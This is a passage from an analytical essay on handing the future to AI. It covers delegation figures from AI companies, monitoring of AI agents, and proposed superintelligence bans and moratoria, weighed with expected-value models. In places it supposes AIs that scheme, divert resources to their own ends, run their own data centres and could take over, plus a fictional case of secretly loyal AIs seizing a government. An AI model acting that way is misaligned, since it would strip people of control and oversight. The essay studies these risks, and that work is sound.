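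Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading companies and several blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies gradually stop selling AIs that tell unwelcome truths. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on their own projects. Those who disagree tend to use AI less, and their share of the economy shrinks. Eventually nobody can compete without a superintelligent AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own ends and passes on the rest. The scenario still requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and Davidson doubts that AIs would stay that way for years while millions of them worked on improving alignment.

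One of Kulveit's coauthors is also unsure whether loyal AIs would prevent disempowerment, and thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because the diplomats would also be better at making threats and committing to them in advance. Neither the paper nor its critics settle this question.

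The dispute matters less to the premise than it might seem. If Davidson is right, a few dozen people keep the power to choose succession and everyone else loses it. That already violates the condition that humanity makes the decision, even if those few dozen people are well informed.

A different criticism, from sociology, is that every feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition (Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). In real societies, people react to what they expect a technology to do, sometimes before it arrives. They form movements, pass laws and fight, so a trend can reverse. Legislators passed the exclusion laws, for example, before AIs had any serious prospect of legal rights. But opposition to gradual disempowerment would have to reach thousands of ordinary decisions about who does which job,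 which are much harder to organize against than a proposal to let AIs vote.

### How much work AIs already lead

The best figures on delegation come from the companies that build AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One copy of Claude studied how people and AIs carried them out, and another rated how far AI had taken over. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a human only supervised. It did none of the tasks entirely without human involvement.

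According to the same report, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. Employees also watch the agents they work with. But a company that checks its AIs mostly with other AIs already trusts them to a considerable degree.

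In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its agents finish the tasks they are assigned. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figure was 23% in March, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. These success rates do not show that agents choose which tasks to do, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research.

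Choosing what to do is closer to the kind of decision that matters for succession. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 programming sessions up to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This division may be shifting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

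Some outside evidence also comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

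These figures come from two companies full of AI enthusiasts and don't measure control over society. Hospitals and courts may be years behind. But it matters if delegation begins in AI research, because the AIs that do the research help build later AI systems. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is also very fast for a change in who leads the work, even if the grading was generous.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

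In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict, though not confidently, that powerful actors will hand off trust too early and decisions too late. They mean that AIs will be able to take over while the risk is still high, and that humans will keep approving decisions long after doing so mostly gets in the way.

They think companies and politicians may automate AI research and bring AI into the armed forces even though the evidence hasn't ruled out that the AIs are scheming. An awkward period could follow in which AIs run their own data centers, improve themselves, and could take over if they tried. Meanwhile, the world would be full of problems that the AIs would solve faster if humans let them. Things might still turn out well, since the AIs may be trustworthy.

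The delegation game suggests why the two handoffs might come in this order. Checking an AI's work takes time, so companies that check less get ahead of those that check more. A quick human signature causes almost no delay, so competition puts little pressure on anyone to abolish it. Formal authority could therefore outlast most of the power behind it. Humanity would still seem to have the choice and could still approve succession, but a refusal would take effect only if the AIs went along with it.

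People might also deliberately hand trust to AIs in an emergency. Kokotajlo's group imagines an arms race on the brink of world war, where leaders conclude that AIs would handle diplomacy and strategy better than they can. One reader thought it could be right to give up control even with a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if every alternative was worse. Another urged Kokotajlo not to treat a handoff as reasonable just because it will probably happen. The leaders would at least be making a decision, but they would be focused on surviving the crisis and have little time to find out whether these AIs should run the world permanently.

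### Whether a moment of decision will come

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a slower process. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's abilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, humans will keep many of the decisions that matter most here, because questions about how society should develop are very open-ended.

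A slower pace gives people more time to notice what is happening, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will make a decision. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is already slow. Much depends on whether people continue to overrule AI after an organization adopts it. A ministry that takes twenty years to adopt AI but then follows its advice without question has only postponed the transfer. A ministry that adopts AI quickly still has a choice if it keeps people who can overrule the AI and sometimes do.

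Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handoff to include a grant of control over the legal system. That step is an obstacle to drifting all the way into succession, and it gives opponents a date and a bill to organize around. But the blogger also compares a good handoff to each generation taking over from the last, which nobody decides. One of the routes the essay favors is to give AIs economic and political rights. Suppose a legislature gave the vote to a million AIs, and their number then doubled every year. They would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 years. The legislators would have made a decision, but they might have thought they were settling a question of fairness to a small minority.

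For such moments to offer a real choice, people would have to recognize them in time, understand what they were deciding, and still be free to refuse. They would be free to refuse only if they had not come to depend on AIs for food, defense and income. For example, a parliament would have trouble voting against its AIs if it could not run the country for a week without them.

### Settlements beyond the reach of one decision

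If humans or their machines settle other star systems, no one may be able to choose for everybody any longer. MacAskill suggests, in his summary for Forethought, that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever got them first could keep them indefinitely, apart from what they traded or gave away, and Earth could not force a distant settlement to accept or reject AI succession.

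Distance makes even consultation difficult. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so a question and its answer would take more than eight years. Across the galaxy, the exchange would take around 200,000 years. If there are 100 independent settlements, and each has a 1% chance per century of handing itself over to AI, the chance that at least one does so within a century is about 63%. The AIs in that settlement might stay there, or they might claim every star system that nobody has reached yet.

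Launching the ships would also hand decisions to AI. Radio signals would take years to reach a distant ship, so nobody on Earth could steer it. An AI on board would have to decide where to go, what to build and perhaps what kind of society to found.

Space settlement would also protect the option in one respect, because no single taboo or tyrant could easily close it everywhere. One settlement could try succession while the others watched, which would be the closest thing to an experiment that anyone has proposed. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar deal, in which humans keep the nearby region of space and AIs shape the distant parts. But people would have to strike the deal before the first ships left. Afterward, different settlements could make different choices, so it would no longer be true that "we can always choose, as a species."

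### A successor that nobody checked

In the worked example, waiting was worth 0.7 because people found out whether the successor was good before they acted. Let q be the chance that competition transfers power before they find out, and g the chance that the AIs it favors are good. Waiting is then worth

0.7(1 − q) + gq

If g is 0.4, the same as for a successor chosen blindly today, and q is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.55. If competition tends to favor worse AIs and g is only 0.2, waiting is worth 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 humans would get from staying in control forever, if they could. If q also rises above 0.6, waiting is worth less than the 0.4 from handing over at once.

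Competition can favor AIs with good traits, since customers like assistants that are honest, patient and kind. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's AIs are already nicer than people. But it's not obvious who would pay for many of the other traits that would make an AI a good successor. A bank that wants an AI to approve loans will test whether it prices risk correctly and obeys the law, but has no reason to ask whether it is conscious. The bank would probably prefer an AI that doesn't revise its values after reading philosophy.

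Even an AI that is good at every job may have values that nobody would want guiding a civilization, and tests of its job performance might never reveal them. A public that deliberately chose to hand over power could check for such values first. It could also set terms, such as a trial period, a share of resources for humans and a procedure for taking power back. If power instead passes to AIs through a long series of business decisions, humans will get such terms only if the AIs offer them.

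## Ways of keeping the choice open, and what they cost

The most ambitious proposal for protecting the later choice is the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best before starting to build it. Ordinary life would carry on in the meantime, but people would put off steps they couldn't take back. Those steps would clearly include handing the future to AI, and might include settling other star systems.

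William MacAskill takes up the idea in *What We Owe the Future* and thinks it could be worth spending many centuries this way. He thinks anything like it is unlikely to happen, but treats it as an ideal to approximate. He would settle for a world that keeps experimenting, with free speech, free movement between societies and many ways of living, so that better moral views have a chance to win out.

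In 2021 Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea". He argued that irreversible change mostly comes from many small choices that add up over decades, and that only a very strong world government could stop people from making them. Such a government might be hard to remove afterward.

This is a strong objection to putting off every irreversible change. Keeping the choice about succession open seems to require much less, since people could let religion, family life and most technology change freely and hold back only the handover to AI. But succession may happen through many small choices. An authority that wanted to prevent it would then have to watch every hospital, bank and army, and would start to resemble the government Hanson had in mind.

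Critics can also say that a long reflection is itself a form of lock-in. MacAskill accepts this up to a point, since people would have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else. Constitutions that protect free speech already do this on a small scale. If only the guardians of the arrangement can end it, and not the people living under it, it has the same structure as permanent authoritarian rule, even if its purpose is kinder.

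In his 2025 essays for Forethought, MacAskill proposed a different goal, viatopia. Unlike a utopia, which is somebody's picture of the best society, a viatopia is a society well placed to reach a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests it would have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, many futures still open and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Hanson's objection has less force here, because nobody has to bring the world to a halt. But the description gives little guidance when keeping one future open makes another harder to reach, which happens often with AI.

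### Commitments that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless somebody reauthorizes them. A law could also lapse after computers had done a certain amount of work, rather than after a set number of years, which might suit a period in which AI brings decades' worth of change in a few years.

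Temporary commitments are an old idea. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent case is Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks temporary commitments make most sense for questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights to give AIs.

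An expiry date works well when a lapse does little harm. But if a ban on superintelligence expired because a legislature was deadlocked, someone could take an irreversible step before anyone had decided to allow it. The terms for ending a ban therefore need at least as much care as the ban itself.

### How the proposed bans would end

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no condition for lifting the ban, so ending it would take a new act of Congress.

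The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

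The permanent ban would cover more than superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do this, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose regulation, but the inference looks sound unless courts read "automate" narrowly.

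The definition of superintelligence matters even more for the later choice, because it includes any AI capable of disempowering humanity, whether or not the AI ever wanted to. Any AI fit to run a civilization would have that capability, so the ban covers every possible good successor, and nobody could legally build one even to study it. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

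The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some people who want to slow AI down also don't seem to want a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, called such a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, writes that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. In November, Casar spoke of a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, which would last until people have the situation under better control.

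In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a halt to building new AI data centers, with a different way of ending it. According to the bill text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, so even a good AI law that didn't expressly end the halt would leave it in place.

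The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public support. The requirement that superintelligence be controllable also creates a difficulty for succession, since an AI that had taken over from humans would no longer be under their control. Meeting both conditions would allow a superintelligence that people could still overrule, and handing the future to it would be a separate decision.

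*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would postpone superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, limit the size of training runs, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the current course carries a greater risk of such rule.

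AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a slower path to superintelligence. In its scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the work, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade rather than a single year.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which both countries declare their computing facilities and the whole world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule of "Total Research Transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but don't release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If one government dislikes what it sees, the two can discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban. People hand over control to the AIs once they are certain that the AIs are fully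 aligned.

Each country also puts its new data centers where its rival could easily seize them, so China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each is supposed to destroy its own machines rather than let the other take them.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues are sympathetic to a complete shutdown of AI progress, which they call Plan S, but think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade. They expect the AI race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. Their example is the START nuclear treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. If such treaties lasted thirty years on average and had the same chance of ending each year, about one in five would last fifty years.

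The table compares the terms. Where a proposal doesn't name a decision-maker, it lists whoever would have to act.

| Proposal | Who could lift it | On what evidence | What research stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress | None specified | Work on systems with none of the precursor traits |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | The new department | A full staff and clear rules | Systems trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, if the ban doesn't cover them |
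| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Anything short of developing superintelligence |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Member governments | Proper safeguards | Work below the training limit that doesn't lead toward superintelligence |
| Plan A | The United States and China, together | Growing confidence in alignment | Most research, if companies publish it |

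Plan A is the only one of these proposals that includes a handover, but the handover may come too late to be a free choice. One reader found it hard to believe that humans would still have any say after ten years among millions of human-level AIs. Plan A's defenders could answer that alignment research would keep pace, but then the choice depends on that research going well throughout the decade.

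The conditions for lifting these bans are also mostly about safety. An AI could meet the strictest of them and still lack the consciousness and individuality that Scott Alexander wants in a successor. A civilization that waited only for safety might have to start investigating those qualities just as the ban ended.

### Refusing to give away power for good

People could also build very capable AIs without giving them power that people couldn't take back. Anthropic says it favors this in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which explains how the company wants its AI to behave. Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers granting them irrevocable high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible.

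That is Anthropic's stated policy. The company can rewrite it, and its rivals never agreed to it. It also fits explicit grants of power, such as a law that puts AIs in charge of the courts, better than it fits gradual dependence. An AI that runs a country's power grid may hold only a license that any minister can cancel, but the minister won't cancel it if nobody else can run the grid. The most direct way to test whether power can still be revoked is to take it back for a while. Few organizations would do that voluntarily, because it costs money and their competitors would keep using AI.

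Some protections are easy to adopt now because nobody yet wants to do what they forbid. MacAskill suggests that new space laws and treaties could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now. Resistance would presumably be strong once a company had a ship ready to leave. The clause would help prevent distant settlements from each deciding about succession for themselves.

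### Conflicts between protections

Inspectors can count chips and power stations, but algorithms are much easier to hide, and better algorithms weaken a limit on computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every five years, which is far slower than recent progress. After fifty years, a system that once took 10^25 operations would take about 10^22, which a single modern AI chip could do in about a year. A government could respond by lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers, or by watching researchers as well as machines. Either way, enforcement would reach further into people's lives each decade and create much of the apparatus a future ruler would need for permanent control.

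Weak enforcement avoids this but doesn't end the delegation game. MacAskill is more hopeful about cooperation than that game would imply, because people already in power have little reason to gamble on a new world order, and realistic levels of spying would make it hard for one great power to race ahead of another in secret. This helps more against large, visible projects than against gradual delegation, where there may be no secret to discover.

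A country with a secure lead could slow down without anyone else's agreement. MacAskill warns that this concentrates power, and that even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needs human labor. He prefers a coalition of democracies with power balanced among them, a fully global project, or a leading country whose power is spread across several companies.

A taboo against creating superintelligence could replace some of the inspectors needed to enforce a ban. People who believe that creating it is wrong will refuse to work on it and report those who do, even when nobody is watching. A ban based on a technical argument is more fragile, because companies that stand to gain from lifting it will pay for counterarguments. But the technical argument at least includes the conditions for ending the ban, whereas a moral conviction may last long after researchers have met them. Regular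 reviews make a ban easier to reconsider, but they also weaken the taboo, since it is hard to treat something as unthinkable when parliament debates it every ten years.

A halt in research has a similar problem. It gives people time to think, but skills decline and there is less new evidence to think about. Another reader of Plan A proposed destroying many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use, and scattering the engineers so that their shared knowledge disappears. This would be much easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, but it would deliberately cause the loss of capacity that threatens the later choice. One reply was that it would also make cheating more valuable, because a hidden project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive lead once everyone else's were gone.

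Plan A carries the opposite risk. The countries in it keep building data centers, so they would have plenty of computing power for safety research. But if the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the machines, the race would resume faster than before. Larsen thinks the expansion is worthwhile only if faster progress brings large benefits, inspections are reliable, and each side would really destroy its machines.

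### A fifty-year moratorium

These conflicts are easier to judge in a single case. Suppose the world's main powers agree in 2030 not to train any AI more capable than those already in use, and the agreement lasts until 2080. In the simplest version, people can keep using existing AIs, but research on anything more capable is illegal. One international agency enforces the limit, and nobody reconsiders the agreement before it ends.

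Somebody who was 20 when the ban began would be 70 when it ended. So almost everyone making the decision in 2080 would have grown up under the ban, probably learning at school that more powerful AI is dangerous, and that might produce a taboo. Their values could also drift over those two generations, and nothing in the agreement would encourage them to keep examining the arguments.

By 2080 the agency would have spent fifty years inspecting data centers around the world, and it would also be the main source of advice on whether the world still needed it. MacAskill's account of how a government might extend its rule in stages begins with leaders who could hold power for only ten years.

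An engineer who was 30 in 2030 would be 80 in 2080, if still alive. Fifty years is close to two generations, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might be long enough for the tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons to disappear. Archives could preserve the old models, but hardly anyone would have experience training a new one at the frontier.

The bare version does the least to counter competitive pressure to delegate, because it limits what AIs can do but not how much people delegate to them. After five decades, the AIs of 2030 might already be running most things when people first formally consider a successor.

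#### Adding a review

A vote every ten years would improve on this in some ways. Politicians would have to defend the ban publicly, which would make it harder for a taboo to replace the reasons for it. The agency would also need fresh approval each decade. But every vote would also be a chance to hand the future to the wrong AI.

The payoffs from the earlier worked example show how large this effect could be: a good successor is worth 1, a bad one 0 and continued human control 0.5. Suppose a candidate successor, perhaps a design from before the ban, is available throughout and has a 40% chance of being good. Each authority judges it correctly 80% of the time. A refusal stands until the next vote, but a handover is final. The table gives the expected value, assuming mistakes are independent and ignoring any loss from delay.

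| Who must approve | One vote, in 2080 | Five votes, one per decade |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two of three authorities | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| All three authorities | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The review clause makes the outcome worse if a single authority decides. Over five votes, that authority would almost certainly accept a good successor, but it would also accept a bad one 67% of the time. This is slightly worse than never handing over. If all three authorities must agree, they would accept a good successor 97% of the time over five votes and a bad one only 4% of the time. Frequent reviews need a high threshold for approval because humanity can correct a mistaken refusal ten years later but can't correct a mistaken handover.

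Real authorities would share advisers and prejudices, and each would tend to repeat its own mistakes, so the differences would be smaller than the table shows. Even so, a review clause without vetoes mainly lowers one risk while raising another, and combining it with vetoes lowers both risks.

#### Protecting research

Protected research would give voters new evidence, without which later votes would only repeat the first. A few laboratories could keep old models running, train small ones, and study how to tell whether an AI is honest or conscious. They could also train young researchers, so that the skills weren't lost when the people who had them in 2030 died. This would help prevent the loss of capacity, and it would help counter taboo by giving respectable people a reason to discuss the subject. It may also slow value drift a little by keeping the arguments in circulation.

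Laboratories also create new risks. If one of them became the only place with advanced AI, its director could be in the position of the fictional Dr. Reeves, whose secretly loyal AIs seized the government. Several laboratories in rival countries, open to one another's inspectors, would make such a takeover harder. Publishing everything would make it harder still, but published algorithms help anyone who wants to break the ban, and publication can't be undone. It seems better to give research on judging AIs more protection than research on making them more capable, although the two overlap.

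#### Dividing authority

The most obvious defense against permanent rule is to divide authority among three blocs, each with its own inspectors. A government that tried to take full control would face two others with inspectors and armies.

However, each bloc could also leave. If a single authority has a 1% chance of abandoning the moratorium in any year, the moratorium has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years. If each of three blocs independently has the same chance of leaving, and one departure restarts the race, that falls to 22%. Dividing power therefore replaces much of the risk of tyranny with a risk of competition. Vetoes also make taboos more powerful, because one bloc that refuses even to consider succession can block it for everybody. If each bloc independently has a 20% chance of refusing to consider it in 2080, the chance that all three would be willing is only 51%.

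The deadlock is the less serious problem, because the bloc might change its mind by the next vote, while a broken agreement could lead within a few years to a handover that nobody could undo. This suggests making the ban hard to lift and penalizing countries that leave it. The other blocs could, for example, cut off a departing country's supply of chips. That threat works only if they can make the chips themselves or control those who do, so the agreement would have to preserve part of the chip industry and spread it across the blocs.

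#### Keeping the power to refuse

None of these additions stops people from depending on the AIs they already have, so the moratorium would need another rule. Before each vote, ministries, hospitals and armies might have to operate for a week with their AIs switched off. Voters would then learn whether refusing a successor was still practical, and officials would practice making decisions themselves. The test would be expensive and occasionally dangerous, and there would be constant pressure to make it easier. Countries that cheated would gain an advantage, so the rule would need its own inspectors.

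Work on the AIs' own values could make losing the choice much less harmful if every other protection failed. MacAskill argues that AIs with good character would give people better advice while humans were in charge. If AIs took over anyway, they might do so without violence and leave people a flourishing society on Earth. Suppose there is an even chance that competition leads to a transfer of power before anyone has checked the successor. Under the earlier formula for unplanned transfers, raising the chance that the resulting AIs are good from 20% to 60% increases the value of waiting from 0.45 to 0.65.
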